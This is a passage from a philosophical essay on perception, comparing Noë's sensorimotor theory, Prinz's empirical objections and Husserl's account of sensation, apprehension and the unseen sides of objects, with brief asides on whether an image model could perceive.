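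Held and Alan Hein tested this with kittens in 1963. They raised the animals in darkness except for a couple of hours a day in the light, when they harnessed them in pairs to a carousel. One kitten walked, and its movement carried the other around in a cradle, so both got roughly the same views. The walkers developed normal vision. The passengers could not guide their paws by sight and, unlike normal kittens, did not avoid an apparent drop called a visual cliff. Noë's explanation is that an animal must move itself to test, and so learn, how stimulation depends on movement.

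Prinz replies that the passenger kittens could see when Held and Hein released them, because they walked around and responded to objects, if clumsily. A kitten that has never used its paws under visual guidance will be bad at it. Likewise, a kitten that steps out over a drop may see the drop but not know that it could fall. The experiment can't distinguish this from a failure to see depth, because the evidence about what the kittens saw came from their behavior. Prinz adds that the passengers recovered quickly and that nobody ever replicated the study. He also cites a 2002 study by Rivière and Lécuyer of human infants with muscle atrophy, whose visual understanding of space was unimpaired. Those infants could presumably still move their eyes, so they are not a perfect match for Noë's passive perceiver. Nobody held the kittens' eyes still either, so the two kittens' stimulation can't have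 been quite identical.

### Images that stay still on the retina

Even when you stare at a point, your eyes make tiny movements. In the 1950s, several laboratories found ways to cancel the effect of these movements, so that an image always fell on the same receptors. The image soon faded from view. Noë treats this as strong evidence that complete paralysis of the eyes would cause blindness.

The fading of stabilized images supports Noë's account less than it might seem to. Noë himself suggests that the fading is probably sensory fatigue, like no longer feeling your glasses on the bridge of your nose. If so, the stimulus stops registering, whereas in experiential blindness it is supposed to keep registering. Prinz notes that people do see a stabilized image at first. He thinks the visual system later discards it because anything that moves exactly with the eye is likely to be a scratch or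 a blood vessel in the eye. He compares this to a lamp with a motion sensor, which needs movement to light up even though its light isn't made of movement. An image model has no such sensory fatigue, even though its picture never changes.

Fading also leaves open whether the eye needs to *move* or only needs its input to change. *Three experiments to test the sensorimotor theory of vision*, Blackmore's (2001) commentary on O'Regan and Noë's article, proposed a test. One person would look around a scene freely. A second would receive exactly the same changing input, but her own eye movements would not affect it. Blackmore thought the second person would be blind if O'Regan and Noë were right, which seems to follow from their requirement of active exploration. She should see a jumpy film if, as is ordinarily thought, the visual system needs changing input from whatever source.

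### Seeing with the skin

Around 1970, Paul Bach-y-Rita built a device that turns a camera's picture into a pattern of vibrations on a blind person's skin. In the version Noë describes, the user wears the camera on her head and the vibrators on her thigh. Later versions send electrical pulses to the torso or the tongue. If the user is free to move around with the camera, after a while she reports objects laid out in space in front of her and can judge their number, relative size and position. One object can block another from view, and she perceives nothing when the lights are off.

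Noë thinks this works because the vibrations change with her movements in much the same way as retinal stimulation does in a sighted person. The signals come from her skin and go to a part of the brain that normally deals with touch, but the skill she uses is largely that of vision. For the same reason, on his account, she has to control the camera herself. If a stranger aimed it, she would get the vibrations but could not learn how they depend on what she does, so she should feel only patterns on her leg.

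Much of the debate concerns whether using the device *feels* like seeing, which is a question about consciousness. Prinz doubts that it feels visual. He compares it to a driver feeling the road through the car, which is still touch, and to a smoke alarm, which doesn't make anyone smell smoke. He thinks users automatically infer from touch where things are. Dell'Anna and Paternoster (2013), in *Phenomenal Consciousness and the Sensorimotor Approach*, note that the device conveys no colour and that Bach-y-Rita was ready to concede that users don't really see. O'Regan and Noë answer that colour-blind and one-eyed people also lack something, yet we still say they see, so seeing comes in degrees.

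Whether the user *perceives* the objects is much less controversial. Prinz grants that she can identify shapes, avoid obstacles and tell when one object overlaps another. So people can perceive distant objects through a sense organ that didn't evolve for that purpose, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that a machine might perceive. The disagreement that matters here is about why controlling the camera helps. To work out where an object is, the user needs to know where the camera is pointing. When she moves it herself, she gets this information from the felt position of her head and from her brain's commands to her muscles. On this explanation, control helps because it provides information, and a reliable reading of the camera's position might work as well, just as the note "camera moved 10 cm" would be enough for the two tiles. An experimenter could test this by giving users the camera's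 position in some other way while a stranger aimed it. If they came to perceive objects in space, this would show that controlling the camera is useful but not necessary.

### Patients who see but cannot reach

Some brain injuries seem to separate seeing from bodily skill altogether. David Milner and Melvyn Goodale argue that visual signals take two largely independent routes through the brain. The dorsal stream runs to the parietal cortex and guides movement, while the ventral stream runs to the temporal cortex and supports recognising things and judging their size and position.

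People with optic ataxia have damage in the parietal cortex. They can say fairly well where an object is and how it is tilted, but when they reach for it, their hand goes to the wrong place or turns the wrong way. Milner and Goodale's patient D.F. had the opposite problem. She couldn't tell blocks of different widths apart by looking, yet when she reached for one, her finger and thumb opened to the right width well before her hand arrived. When the experimenters asked her to show a block's width with her finger and thumb without picking it up, her answers were unrelated to its real width. Healthy people show a milder version of this pattern. When Bruce Bridgeman and his colleagues moved a target and then turned it off, people pointed accurately to its new position whether or not they had noticed it move.

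If people with optic ataxia see well but have lost the skill of acting on what they see, then seeing doesn't seem to consist in bodily skill. Noë replies that he claims only that perception depends on sensorimotor knowledge, not that it is for guiding action. A patient who can't guide her hand to a cup may still know how the cup's appearance would change if she leaned over. Similarly, D.F.'s good grip doesn't show that she has normal sensorimotor knowledge, so she isn't an example of someone who has that knowledge but still can't see.

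The reply is consistent, but it rules out reaching and grasping as the most obvious outward tests of sensorimotor knowledge, since neither success nor failure at them now shows whether someone has it. Noë needs another test, or the only sign that optic ataxia patients have this knowledge will be that they can see. A suitable test might be to show a patient a scene that shifts the wrong way when she turns her head, and find out whether it surprises her.

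In a related objection, Prinz notes that the brain areas known to relate sight to movement are in the dorsal stream, which seems to work outside awareness. Noë therefore has to suppose that the ventral stream deals with movement too, and Prinz says there is no evidence for this. However, his argument is about visual *awareness* and doesn't directly apply to perception. D.F. adjusted her grip accurately to the width of the blocks, so someone who accepts unconscious perception could say that she perceived the widths without being aware of them.

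### Causes and constituents

Even if Noë were right about what happened in every one of these cases, Prinz would still reject his conclusion, because the cases would show only that sensorimotor knowledge *affects* perception. Prinz compares them to the McGurk effect, in which seeing a speaker's lips move changes the sound you hear. We conclude from this effect that the visual system influences the auditory system, not that hearing is partly made of vision or that blind people can't hear. Block made the same objection in his 2005 review of *Action in Perception*, arguing that Noë had mistaken a causal contribution for a constitutive one.

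The objection is good, and more experiments of the same kind wouldn't answer it, for the reason that worried Hurley. The two views differ about whether anything could perceive without sensorimotor knowledge. Noë says nothing could, and he accepts that a perceiver without it would refute him.

Prinz thinks we can already refute Noë by pointing to people whose perception survives spinal injuries, paralysed eye muscles, Lou Gehrig's disease or damage to the parts of the brain that control action. But these people have lost some capacity for movement, and Noë requires an understanding of movement, which they may well have kept. Prinz counts them as evidence because he reads Noë as holding that sensations themselves consist of possible movements, in which case disabling the motor system should abolish them. He bases this reading on an argument about rules of the form "if you make movement M, you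 will have sensation S". Such a rule mentions S, so S must be identifiable apart from any movement, and Prinz concludes that Noë can't rest his theory on such rules. It isn't clear why not. Noë's account of S.B. depends on the patient having visual sensations he doesn't understand, so Noë can accept that we have sensations before we know the rules, and say that perceiving them as a face or a window also requires knowing the rules.

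The newly sighted children who fell for illusions come closer to being a counterexample to Noë's account than anyone on Prinz's list, because they had had little time to learn how what they saw depended on their movements. But they had had some time, and a lifetime of touch. An image model trained only on unrelated photographs has had neither. If it judged shapes correctly from every angle, Prinz could cite it as a perceiver without sensorimotor knowledge, but Noë would say that it was only sorting pictures, and we could not tell from its scores which of them was right.

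## Husserl on sensation and apprehension

When the surgeon spoke, S.B. took the blur in front of him for a face. Noë is interested in what S.B. did not yet know about movement, whereas Husserl's theory is about how S.B. took the blur for a face. S.B. already had visual sensations before he did so, so something further, which Husserl called apprehension (*Auffassung*), must have made them the appearance of a face.

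Husserl (2001), in *The Shorter Logical Investigations*, an abridged translation of his book of 1900–1901, starts from the observation that we see coloured things, not sensations of colour, and hear the singer's song, not sensations of tone. When we see a cup, sensations are part of the seeing, but we don't see them. Husserl says that we live through these sensations but not through the cup, because a cup isn't part of anyone's experience.

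Husserl uses "sensation" to mean a piece of conscious experience, which is more than registering a stimulus. This matters a great deal to whether a machine could have what he describes, though it makes little difference to his arguments for apprehension.

Living through a sensation is also different from overlooking something. When you look at a house, you may not notice the trees in view behind it, but you could look at them instead. In *Introduction to logic and theory of knowledge*, a translation of lectures from 1906–07, Husserl (2008) points out that sensations are not in the background in this way. To perceive them, you have to turn from the house to your own seeing of it, a step he calls reflection. A painter does something similar when she stops looking at a white cup and asks which grey to mix for its shaded side.

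The English translation often renders *Auffassung* (apprehension) as "interpretation", which makes it sound as if it takes effort. Husserl calls apprehension an "act", but he warns that the word must not suggest any activity. You see a cup without inspecting patches of grey and concluding that a cup is there.

### The wax figure and the box

Husserl describes visiting a waxworks and seeing a lady on the stairs who seems to recognise him. A moment later, he realises his mistake and sees a wax figure instead.

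Suppose you are the visitor, and you stand still while the light stays the same. The pink of the cheek and the gleam of the eyes don't change when you make your discovery, and let us assume that your visual sensations don't either. But you now see something that can't speak and would feel cold, where before you saw someone who might speak to you and whose hand would be warm. If sensations alone determined what you see, this change could not happen, so the difference must lie in how you apprehend your sensations.

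Your sensations probably would not stay exactly the same. Your eyes keep moving, and people usually realize that a figure is wax because they notice something new, such as that she hasn't blinked. But Husserl's argument requires only that the same sensations could occur with a different apprehension. And even if the unblinking eyes prompt the change, you then see the whole figure as a waxwork rather than a woman, including the dress and hands, which you may not have looked at again.

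Perhaps only your opinion has changed, and you see what you saw before but judge it differently. Husserl's description of the aftermath makes this unlikely. He says that the lady and the wax figure go on competing, and your gaze wanders from one to the other, although you believe only in the wax. The lady can still seem to beckon when you are certain that nobody is there. So how the figure appears can shift while your belief stays put. (In the *Logical Investigations* the example has a slightly different job. Husserl uses it to deny that perceiving is made up of a neutral presentation with belief added on top.)

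In his other argument, the object stays the same while the sensations change. When you turn and tilt a box, your sensations change, yet you see one box the whole time. If the box you see were your sensations, you would see a new object at every turn. According to Husserl, you see one box because you take the different sensations in the same sense and are aware, without having to think about it, that they present the same thing.

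Husserl's argument of 1900–1901 shows only that perceiving a box can't consist in having any particular set of sensations. It doesn't explain how people perceive the same box as their sensations change. Noë would say that they understand how turning the box changes their sensory stimulation, and Husserl himself gave bodily movement a large role in his lectures of 1907.

Husserl also held that apprehension has limits. In the sixth of the *Investigations* he distinguishes the sensations, what we take them as, and how we take them. We can be aware of the same cup by seeing it, by looking at a picture of it or by reading a description. The written marks are connected to the cup only arbitrarily, because any marks could carry the same meaning. But Husserl says that when we see an object, only sensations that resemble its features can present them, so we can't take any sensation as anything we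 like. He admitted that he could not explain what makes the same content work as a sign on one occasion and as part of seeing on another, and he thought the difference was basic.

### What Husserl means by "appearance"

It is easy to misread all this, because Husserl found three uses of the word "appearance" in circulation and sometimes moved between them himself. If a lamp is standing in front of you, its appearance could be:

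1. your experience of seeing the lamp;
2. the lamp, as it appears to you here and now;
3. the sensations of colour and shape that you live through in seeing it.

Husserl thought the second meaning was probably the original one and the third was misleading. The third encourages people to confuse a sensation of colour with the colour of the lamp, and then to suppose that the lamp is a bundle of sensations. But the lamp's brass is the same colour all over, while your sensations vary with every reflection.

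When someone contrasts a mere "sensory appearance" with the apprehension of it, the phrase must mean sensations, as in the third use. The contrast would make no sense in the first two uses, where the lamp is already appearing, because on Husserl's account it can appear only if you have apprehended your sensations. Likewise, the claim that apprehension turns sensations into appearances means that sensations aren't appearances of a lamp until you apprehend them.

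### Seeing a cup and seeing a picture of one

A photograph of a cup involves three things: the sheet of paper, which you could fold; the cup that appears in it, which may be five centimetres high and grey; and the real cup it depicts, which is white and in the kitchen. Husserl found this threefold structure in what he called image consciousness, and Fantelli (2024) discusses it in *Pictorial Appearances*. When you perceive a cup, the cup itself is in front of you, but when you look at the photograph, the paper is in front of you and you are aware of the real cup only through the small grey one.

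Husserl argues that a thing becomes a picture only for someone who perceives it and takes it as standing for something else. Resemblance, however exact, does not make the photograph a picture of the cup. Two cups from the same set resemble each other far more closely than either resembles its photograph, but neither depicts the other.

Husserl used this against the theory that we perceive things by having images of them in our minds. An inner image would represent the cup only if someone took it as an image, and to do that they would first have to be aware of the image. If being aware of anything required an image, they would need a second image to be aware of the first, then a third, and so on without end. O'Regan and Noë reject inner copies as unnecessary, whereas Husserl argues that even a perfect copy would not help explain perception. If he is right, finding a cup-shaped pattern of activity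 inside an image model would not show that the model sees a cup.

They would not have shown that it sees a *picture* of a cup either. Fantelli considers the prisoners in Plato's cave, who have been chained since childhood so that they can look only at shadows on a wall. He imagines that they have never been able to move any part of their bodies. Plato supposes they see the shadows and mistake them for reality. Fantelli thinks they could not see shadows *as* shadows, since they have no ordinary objects to contrast them with, and that they probably wouldn't see much at all. Pictures differ from other things in how they change as we move. If you walk past a real cup, a hidden handle may come into view, but if you walk past a photograph of the cup, the handle stays hidden.

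The first half of this is convincing. Someone who has seen only images has no reason to treat them as images, and neither does a system trained only on photographs. The second half is more speculative, because nobody has raised a person that way. The infants with muscle atrophy whom Prinz cites are weak evidence against it.

### Whether there is any raw material

In *Ideas*, Husserl called sensations *hyle* (Greek for "matter") and the apprehension that animates them *morphe* ("form"). He thought this pairing ran through nearly all of phenomenology. The names suggest that apprehension shapes a raw material, and many later readers have objected that perception contains no such material.

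De Palma (2009), in *Das Schema Inhalt-Auffassung in Husserls Denken*, traces the scheme to Husserl's theory of language. Husserl thought that words were the best illustration of apprehension. For example, you admire some arabesques as decoration, then realise that they are writing, and the same lines now mean something. De Palma thinks this is a bad model for perception, because the link between a sign and its meaning is arbitrary. If sensations were like letters, only convention would make these sensations present a cup rather than a tree. Husserl can answer that sensations have to resemble what they present. But according to De Palma, sensations then work as inner pictures, which returns Husserl to the theory he had refuted.

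Husserl would presumably say that we perceive signs and pictures, whereas we only live through sensations. De Palma doesn't think this helps, since whatever we interpret must already be an object for us. That is true of letters and photographs, but not of everything a perceiver uses. People locate a sound partly by the delay between its reaching one ear and the other, and they don't have to perceive the delay first. But they don't live through the delay either. The example makes Husserl's scheme look reasonable as an account of how perceiving comes about, but he meant it as a description of what we experience.

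De Palma also has a good objection to the wax figure example. Both before and after the discovery, the visitor sees a solid, human-shaped thing standing on some stairs, and he changes his mind about what kind of thing it is. He never has unformed sensations that he then takes as a lady. The example therefore shows that we can take an object in two ways, but not that there is a stage at which sensations are not yet of any object.

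Touch provides a better example, because what you apprehend in two ways really is a sensation. When you run your hand over a table, you feel that the table is smooth. You can also attend to your hand and feel the pressure and movement in your fingers. *The Later Husserl*, a study of his mature philosophy, reports that Husserl regarded this as one sensation apprehended in two ways, as a property of the table and as a feeling in the hand. But the study also suggests that it might be better to say the sensation itself has two sides, and that we can attend to either. If so, the sensation referred to the table from the start, and no separate act had to add that reference.

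Husserl himself moved some way in this direction. De Palma collects the evidence, much of it from lectures and manuscripts that Husserl never published. In 1904–05, Husserl said that we cannot apprehend a given content in just any sense. In *Thing and Space*, he noted that a sensation of tone cannot present a colour. By 1909, he said that when we perceive a colour, we do not have the colour as raw content and then an apprehension that makes it appear. In *Ideas*, he seems to return to the older picture when he speaks of matter and form, but he also says that any change in the sensory matter makes what appears objectively different.

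In his later work on passive synthesis, Husserl argued that sensory contents group themselves by similarity and stand out by contrast before the perceiver does anything with them. If two similar trees appear side by side, you can't help seeing them as a pair. De Palma notes that these laws match those the Gestalt psychologists found for how people see dots and lines as grouped. Apprehension also can't join just any appearances. In an example from *The Later Husserl*, nobody could take the underside of a dining table and the front of a haystack as two appearances of one object. A good match isn't enough either, since the front of one sheet of paper matches the back of another. Husserl thought that one appearance must also pass continuously into the next, which is where bodily movement becomes relevant.

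Al-Saji, in *The Site of Affect in Husserl’s Phenomenology*, reaches a similar conclusion from the second book of *Ideas*, where Husserl says that a new stimulus changes a field of sensation that is already there, rather than producing a sensation as if for the first time. On Al-Saji's reading, we arrive at single, uninterpreted sensations afterwards, by reflecting, and they were never part of the experience.

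In 1930, Husserl asked himself whether his idea that sensory data come first and are apprehended only later was a leftover from the old psychology. "But how else should one put it?" he added. *Sensations and Phenomenology* suggests that he may have taken over the theory of sensation without ever questioning it, but the 1930 note shows that he eventually did, though he found no replacement that satisfied him. De Palma agrees that Husserl never gave up this scheme for good, and *Meaningfulness and Meaninglessness of the Hyletic in Husserl’s Phenomenology* argues that between 1901 and 1913 he always thought that perception rests on sensations.

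We probably have to give up the idea of formless sensations. The argument from the box still holds, because it requires only that your sensations change while the box you see remains the same, however orderly those sensations are. A weaker version of the argument from the wax figure also holds. What reaches the senses limits what a perceiver can take it to be, but often leaves more than one possibility. For example, the photograph fits either of the two tiles, so a perceiver who sees the tile as small goes beyond what the photograph shows and may be wrong. De Palma himself keeps the scheme for signs and pictures, where we do first perceive an object and then take it as something more.

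The criticism also implies that the input must have some stable order. Husserl wondered whether a mind could have everything that reasoning requires and yet have only a meaningless tumult of sensations. Apprehension could not give such a mind a world, because nothing in its sensations would hold together long enough to be apprehended as a thing.

### A function or a conscious act

One can understand apprehension as a function, namely whatever takes a system from sensory input to an object that the input is of. Any system that performed this function would apprehend, conscious or not. One can also understand apprehension as a kind of experience, which only a conscious subject can have.

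Several passages favour the functional reading. Husserl uses the word "act" without implying activity, so apprehension doesn't require someone who sets about interpreting. In the *Logical Investigations* he also denies that a relation to a self is essential to an experience of an object, though he later gave the self a larger role. He identifies apprehension largely by what it does, which is to make the same sensations present different objects and different sensations present the same one. De Palma quotes a passage in which Husserl imagines a consciousness before all experience. It would have sensations, but they would mean nothing to it, because the interpretation that refers them to objects develops through experience. This makes apprehension sound like something a system could learn. Husserl's later laws of similarity and contrast give the same impression, because they depend on the sensory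 contents and not on what anyone does with them.

But the imagined newcomer is already conscious. Husserl is describing what experience adds to a mind that has sensations, not how something without a mind might come to perceive. The texts that support the opposing view are also more explicit. Husserl calls apprehension a "mode of consciousness" that we live through just as we live through sensations. He says that for a content to "function" as the presentation of something can only mean a difference that we find in experience, and he sets aside unconscious processes and events in the nervous system. According to *The Later Husserl*, he also held that an appearance is always an appearance *for* someone, and that a thing in space can appear only to a subject with a body.

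The conscious reading, then, is clearly right as an interpretation of Husserl. He treats perceiving as a kind of conscious experience throughout, whereas psychologists who study subliminal perception distinguish the two. But he gives no argument against the functional reading. He leaves out unconscious processes because his method is to describe experience, which is no reason to think that unconscious perception is impossible. His examples don't supply a reason either. The box shows that a perceiver must be able to treat changing input as coming from one thing, and the wax figure shows that she must be able to treat similar input as coming from different things, but neither shows that she must be conscious of doing so.

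For Husserl, sensations are lived through by a conscious subject, so a machine that isn't conscious, such as a camera chip, has no sensations to apprehend. Philosophers or engineers can still borrow the function of apprehension from him without requiring consciousness, as long as they don't attribute the resulting view to him. They would then be asking whether a system gets from what its sensors register to an object it can be right or wrong about, which is close to what Burge requires of a perceiver.

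## How unseen sides are perceived: Husserl and Noë compared

Suppose a white cup stands on your desk with some writing on its far side, an example from *Visual perception and self-movement* (Overgaard, 2012). No light reaches you from the writing, the rest of the back, or the patch of desk that the cup hides. Yet the cup looks like a complete thing with one side towards you, not like a curved white shell with nothing behind it. This sense that the unseen sides of a thing are there, although nothing from them reaches the senses, is what Noë calls perceptual presence. The problem is to explain what it consists in, since it can't consist in seeing those sides.

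Overgaard takes from Husserl an argument that we couldn't perceive objects without an awareness of their unseen sides. When you turn a cup, your sensations change, but you go on seeing one cup. Overgaard argues that the later views can count as views of that same, unchanged cup only if you already took it, at first glance, to be something that could be seen from other sides.

### Inference, imagination and stored models

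Noë (2006), in *Experience of the world in time*, argues that you don't simply infer that the cup has a back, because thinking that something is out of view differs from its *looking* as if something is out of view. A tomato looks as though it has a back, whereas a closed purse doesn't look as though it has money in it, even if you are certain that it does. Overgaard adds that the things on his desk look complete even when he glances at them while thinking about something else.

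These replies work against conscious inference, but not against the kind psychologists usually have in mind, in which the visual system supplies missing information without the person noticing. A demonstration by Vebjørn Ekroll and his colleagues, described in Bower's *Do We Visually Experience Objects' Occluded Parts?*, is better evidence that the sense of an object's back isn't a belief. Half a kiwi fruit, held well above a table with its round side up, looks like a whole kiwi from above. It seems to shrink to a half when it is lowered to the table, and to grow when it is raised again. The person holding it knows all along that it is half a kiwi, so their beliefs can't be what makes the other half seem to be there.

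Husserl argued in 1907 that imagination can't explain unseen sides either. When you imagine a cup, you imagine it from somewhere, with one side showing and the other hidden. The imagined cup therefore has an unseen back too, and imagination can't explain how the back differs from the front, because you are imagining both. This is a good argument against imagination as a general explanation of unseen sides. It is weaker against the view that, in perception, you see the front and imagine only the back, though anyone who holds that view still has to explain why the back doesn't look as it would from behind.

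Overgaard also rejects the idea that we build inner models of everything hidden. His desk is full of books, papers and pens, and he thinks modelling all their hidden parts would be too much work, even unconsciously. This argument isn't convincing, because we can't tell by reflection how much work our brains can do, and a model could be sketchy, with little more than "cup-shaped" for the cup.

Noë has a different reason for distrusting inner pictures. In one of O'Regan's demonstrations, people look at a photograph of a street scene while a car in the middle slowly changes from red to blue. The change is easy to see if you attend to it, but people who aren't attending miss it and notice no gap in the scene. Noë concludes that their sense of the car's colour doesn't consist in seeing it. But the car is in plain view, unlike the writing on the cup. Laasik (2011), in *On perceptual presence*,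 argues that Noë treats the presence of whole objects and the presence of unattended detail as one problem, and that the two need very different solutions. Even if Noë is right about the car, a stored model might still explain the back of the cup.

So the brain could still have an unconscious, sketchy model. But we would also need to know what that model must contain for the cup to look complete. Husserl and Noë both answer this question by referring to how the cup's appearance would change if you moved.

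### Husserl's horizons and the if-then link

An adumbration (*Abschattung*) is Husserl's term for the one-sided way a thing or its property appears at a given moment. The elliptical look of the cup's rim from an angle is an adumbration of its round shape, and the grey of the cup's shaded side is an adumbration of its white. Husserl's (2001) *Self-giving in perception*, a chapter of his lectures on passive synthesis, describes perception as constantly claiming to do something that, by its nature, it can't do. We perceive the whole cup, but it only ever appears to us from one side.

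The present appearance makes up for this by pointing to further ones, which Husserl calls its horizon. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl* distinguishes an inner horizon from an outer one. The finer detail you expect to see in the glaze if you come closer belongs to the inner horizon. The outer horizon includes the cup's other sides and the things around it. Rump (2017), in *Making sense of the lived body and the lived world*, however, counts an object's own back as part of its inner horizon. A horizon can be vague. You may anticipate that the back has some colour without anticipating that it is white.

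The experience of your own movement and posture, which Husserl calls kinaestheses, connects one appearance to the next. The eyes, head, trunk and legs each have a range of possible movements, and these ranges combine, so you can bring something on your left into view by turning your eyes, head or whole body. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that Husserl mainly means the experience of being able to move, rather than feelings in the muscles and joints. You can have this experience while sitting still.

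As Al-Saji explains, a sensation of white can present the white of a cup, but a kinaesthetic sensation, such as the feeling of turning your neck, resembles nothing in the cup and presents none of its properties. Instead it "motivates" the sequence of visual appearances, so that after a given turn of the head, a particular view belongs next. Husserl puts the connection in the form "if I move in this way, then these appearances will follow". In a passage Rump quotes, Husserl says that such movements are mostly involuntary but still in a sense active, whereas what they bring into view isn't up to us.

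We can write this as a function. For a cup at rest in steady light, the function assigns an appearance *a*(*k*) to each bodily position *k*. Your present view is its value at your current position, and the cup's horizon is roughly its values at the other positions, most of which you know only in outline. If the view changes from *a*(*k*₁) to *a*(*k*₂) while you move from *k*₁ to *k*₂, the cup has stayed where it was. If the view changes in the same way while you remain at *k*₁, the cup has turned. The sequence of views is the same in both cases, so only the kinaestheses distinguish them.

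The back of the cup is therefore present as something you could bring into view. Husserl coined the word *Vermöglichkeit*, from the German for "ability" and "possibility", for a possibility that you are able to realise. This distinguishes the back of the cup from other things we are aware of without their being given to us. When you see that a friend is sad, for instance, Husserl thinks you are aware of her own experience of the sadness, which you could never bring into view by walking around her.

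### Noë on presence as access

Noë also holds that the back of the cup is present because it is available. He says you have access to it now because you implicitly understand that moving your eyes or body would bring it into view, and that movements of the cup would also change what you experience. He means this to match how seeing feels. With the back of a tomato, it feels "as if you can almost see it" and as if you know how to get it into view, rather than as if you see it or merely think it is there.

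Noë applies the same explanation to the front. No single look takes in every detail of even the nearest patch of glaze, so the front is also present as something you can explore further, and your access to the front and to the back differs only in degree. Husserl would partly agree, since he thinks the front has an inner horizon. But he also holds that sensations present only the front, which makes the difference more than one of degree.

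The purse is a problem for Noë. You can get at the money by moving, and you know how, yet the purse doesn't look as if it has money in it. Noë says that the access must be immediate and familiar, and of a special sensorimotor kind. He is probably thinking of how leaning slightly brings a little more of the cup's side into view, while leaning never reveals the money. Access alone wouldn't distinguish the two cases. In a later book he writes that "perceptual presence is availability", and Mortensen (2013), in a review, *A. Noë, Varieties of presence*, explains that for Noë objects are available in thought as well as in perception, and the skills involved determine how they are present. Noë's *Concept Pluralism, Direct Perception, and the Fragility of Presence* treats concepts and sensorimotor skills as two kinds of skills of access. The money, then, is available to you through one kind of skill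 and the cup's back through another. This view is consistent, but it explains perceptual presence mostly by the kind of skill involved, when access was supposed to explain it.

Andy Clark raised a different difficulty. When a soprano holds a high note for a long time, the note comes to sound long. The earlier part of the note seems to contribute to how it sounds now, yet nobody has access to that part, because it is over. Noë replies that the past sound isn't present at all. On his view, you hear the current sound as the continuation of something, with a trajectory, because you understand the pattern it is following. He may well be right, but if understanding a pattern can make a sound seem long without access to the rest of it, an opponent can say that understanding a shape makes a cup look complete without access to the rest of the cup.

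### One walk around the cup

As you walk around the desk with your eyes on the cup, its surface disappears from view at one edge while new surface appears at the other. The writing comes into view, and eventually you are back where you started. Husserl thought it was important that this sequence has no gaps, because that gives you the experience of a closed surface. Four separate photographs of the sides wouldn't do this in the same way.

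Overgaard sets out what happens when the expected change fails to come:

| What you do | What a cup at rest shows you | What you see if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move your head to one side | The cup shifts the other way in your view | The cup is moving |
| Walk towards it | It steadily takes up more of your view | It is backing away or shrinking |
| Walk around it | New parts of its surface keep appearing | It is turning as you walk |

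In the last row, the view of the cup stays the same. A camera fixed on the cup would record no change, but you would see the cup turning so that the same side always faces you. On Husserl's account, your kinaestheses motivated one run of appearances and you got another, so you apprehend the cup differently. On Noë's account, your stimulation didn't vary as your practical grasp of a stationary cup led you to expect. I see no difference here between the two accounts' predictions, and the distortions that goggle-wearers reported fit both equally well.

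The writing is a different kind of surprise. If you had expected a plain white back, you were wrong about what the back was like, but it came into view when it should have, and you go on seeing the same cup. Rump gives a more dramatic example. You are talking to a friend at a yard sale and walk past what looks like an antique lacquered cabinet. Behind the front panel it has rounded corners and almost no depth. You stop mid-sentence because something feels out of place, and then work out that it must be a sculpture or a theatre prop. You hadn't told yourself that the cabinet would be as deep as it was wide, and you had hardly been attending to it. Husserl would say that the anticipation of depth belonged to the cabinet's horizon, and that its failure changes the horizon, so you no longer expect the doors to open.

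### How close the two accounts are

Overgaard thinks Husserl deeply influenced Noë's treatment of the problem, although he had come across only one reference to Husserl in Noë's writings. That reference is to the 1907 lectures, which contain all the ideas at issue. Rump calls Husserl's account of the lived body a precursor of Noë's sensorimotor knowledge, which is a more cautious claim, because a precursor need not be an influence. Bar (2020), in *The Forgotten Phenomenology*, agrees that Husserl had already said much of what Noë and his allies say about self-movement, but he thinks they left out the more important part.

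The two accounts are most alike in explaining perception by two ingredients. Husserl holds that an apprehension makes sensations the appearance of an object, and Noë holds that a skill makes stimulation the perception of one. In both accounts, what reaches the senses comes only from the front of the cup, while the apprehension or skill concerns the whole cup. But Husserl's sensations and apprehension are both parts of conscious experience, whereas Noë's stimulation happens to a body.

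Husserl and Noë also seem to mean different things by the ability to move. For Husserl, it is a capacity that you experience as yours, as an "I can". Noë's "sensorimotor skills" sounds like a term from physiology, and an anonymous reviewer of Overgaard's chapter objected that such skills have no basis in experience. Overgaard suspects that Noë does want them to be based in experience, and wonders why he then chose the physiological vocabulary. The choice matters for any creature or machine that reliably adjusts to how its input changes as it moves but experiences nothing as an "I can". It would fail Husserl's condition, and whether it failed Noë's would depend on which of his phrases one took literally.

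This difference comes from their different aims. Husserl wanted to describe experience from within. For him the if-then link is part of how experience is structured, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading it as the claim that head movements cause views. Noë's laws relate physical movements to sensory stimulation, and a scientist could measure both. Bar objects to this naturalism and thinks Husserl's phenomenology was largely an attempt to overcome it. That is a fair account of Husserl's aims, but it doesn't show that Noë's laws are false, because Husserl's description and the scientist's measurements could both be correct.

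However, Husserl and Noë both state the problem of perceptual presence as one about what seeing is like, so neither separates perceiving from being conscious. The problem can also be stated without reference to consciousness. Someone who picks up the cup puts her fingers round the back without first checking that it has one. A creature that did this reliably would be treating the cup as having an unseen side, whether or not it had any felt sense of one, and we could still ask what enabled it to do so.

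Rump mainly criticizes Noë for making perception depend almost entirely on what the perceiver does and too little on the perceived world. He imagines that the cabinet meets your sensorimotor expectations exactly, yet suddenly looks familiar and gives you a feeling of nostalgia you can't place. Your grasp of movement hasn't failed, so he concludes that something else must explain the change. That seems right, but it may not be a serious problem for Noë, who says there is no sharp line between sensorimotor knowledge and the other knowledge that perceivers use. Understanding speech, for example, also takes knowledge of the language and the culture. Noë could explain the cabinet's familiarity in the same way.

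Bar objects that Noë leaves out other people. On his reading, Husserl explains the hidden side partly by the perceiver's understanding that others could see it. Other people do add something that walking around a cup can't, because someone sitting opposite you sees the back while you see the front. If you walk to the back yourself, you lose sight of the front. A similar problem arises for space as a whole. You can look at a cup from anywhere, but you can't walk away from yourself and look back. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a "hole" in space that moves with you and that only others can fill, because to them you are over there.

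Other people can't be the whole explanation, though. Overgaard points out that before you can think of someone as seeing the back of the cup, that person has to appear to you as a thing in space, with sides you can't see. Other perceivers may well be needed for the idea of a single shared space, but it is less plausible that they are needed for a cup to look as if it has a back. Bar himself concludes that Noë covers the necessary conditions of animal perception but leaves out what is special to human perception, such as language, history and culture. If so, the omission is serious for a theory of human life but much less so for the question of what it takes to perceive at all.

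### Whether we perceive hidden sides at all

Bower thinks Husserl and Noë both misdescribe how we see objects. He agrees that we see solid, three-dimensional things, but denies that we do so by perceptually experiencing the parts that are out of sight.

One of his arguments is that adding parts doesn't produce a whole. If seeing the front gives you only a part, then some sense of the back adds only another part, and you are left with a collection. This isn't a strong objection to Husserl, because he treats the further appearances as appearances of the cup you already see, not as extra pieces. They belong to the cup because of how each appearance passes into the next.

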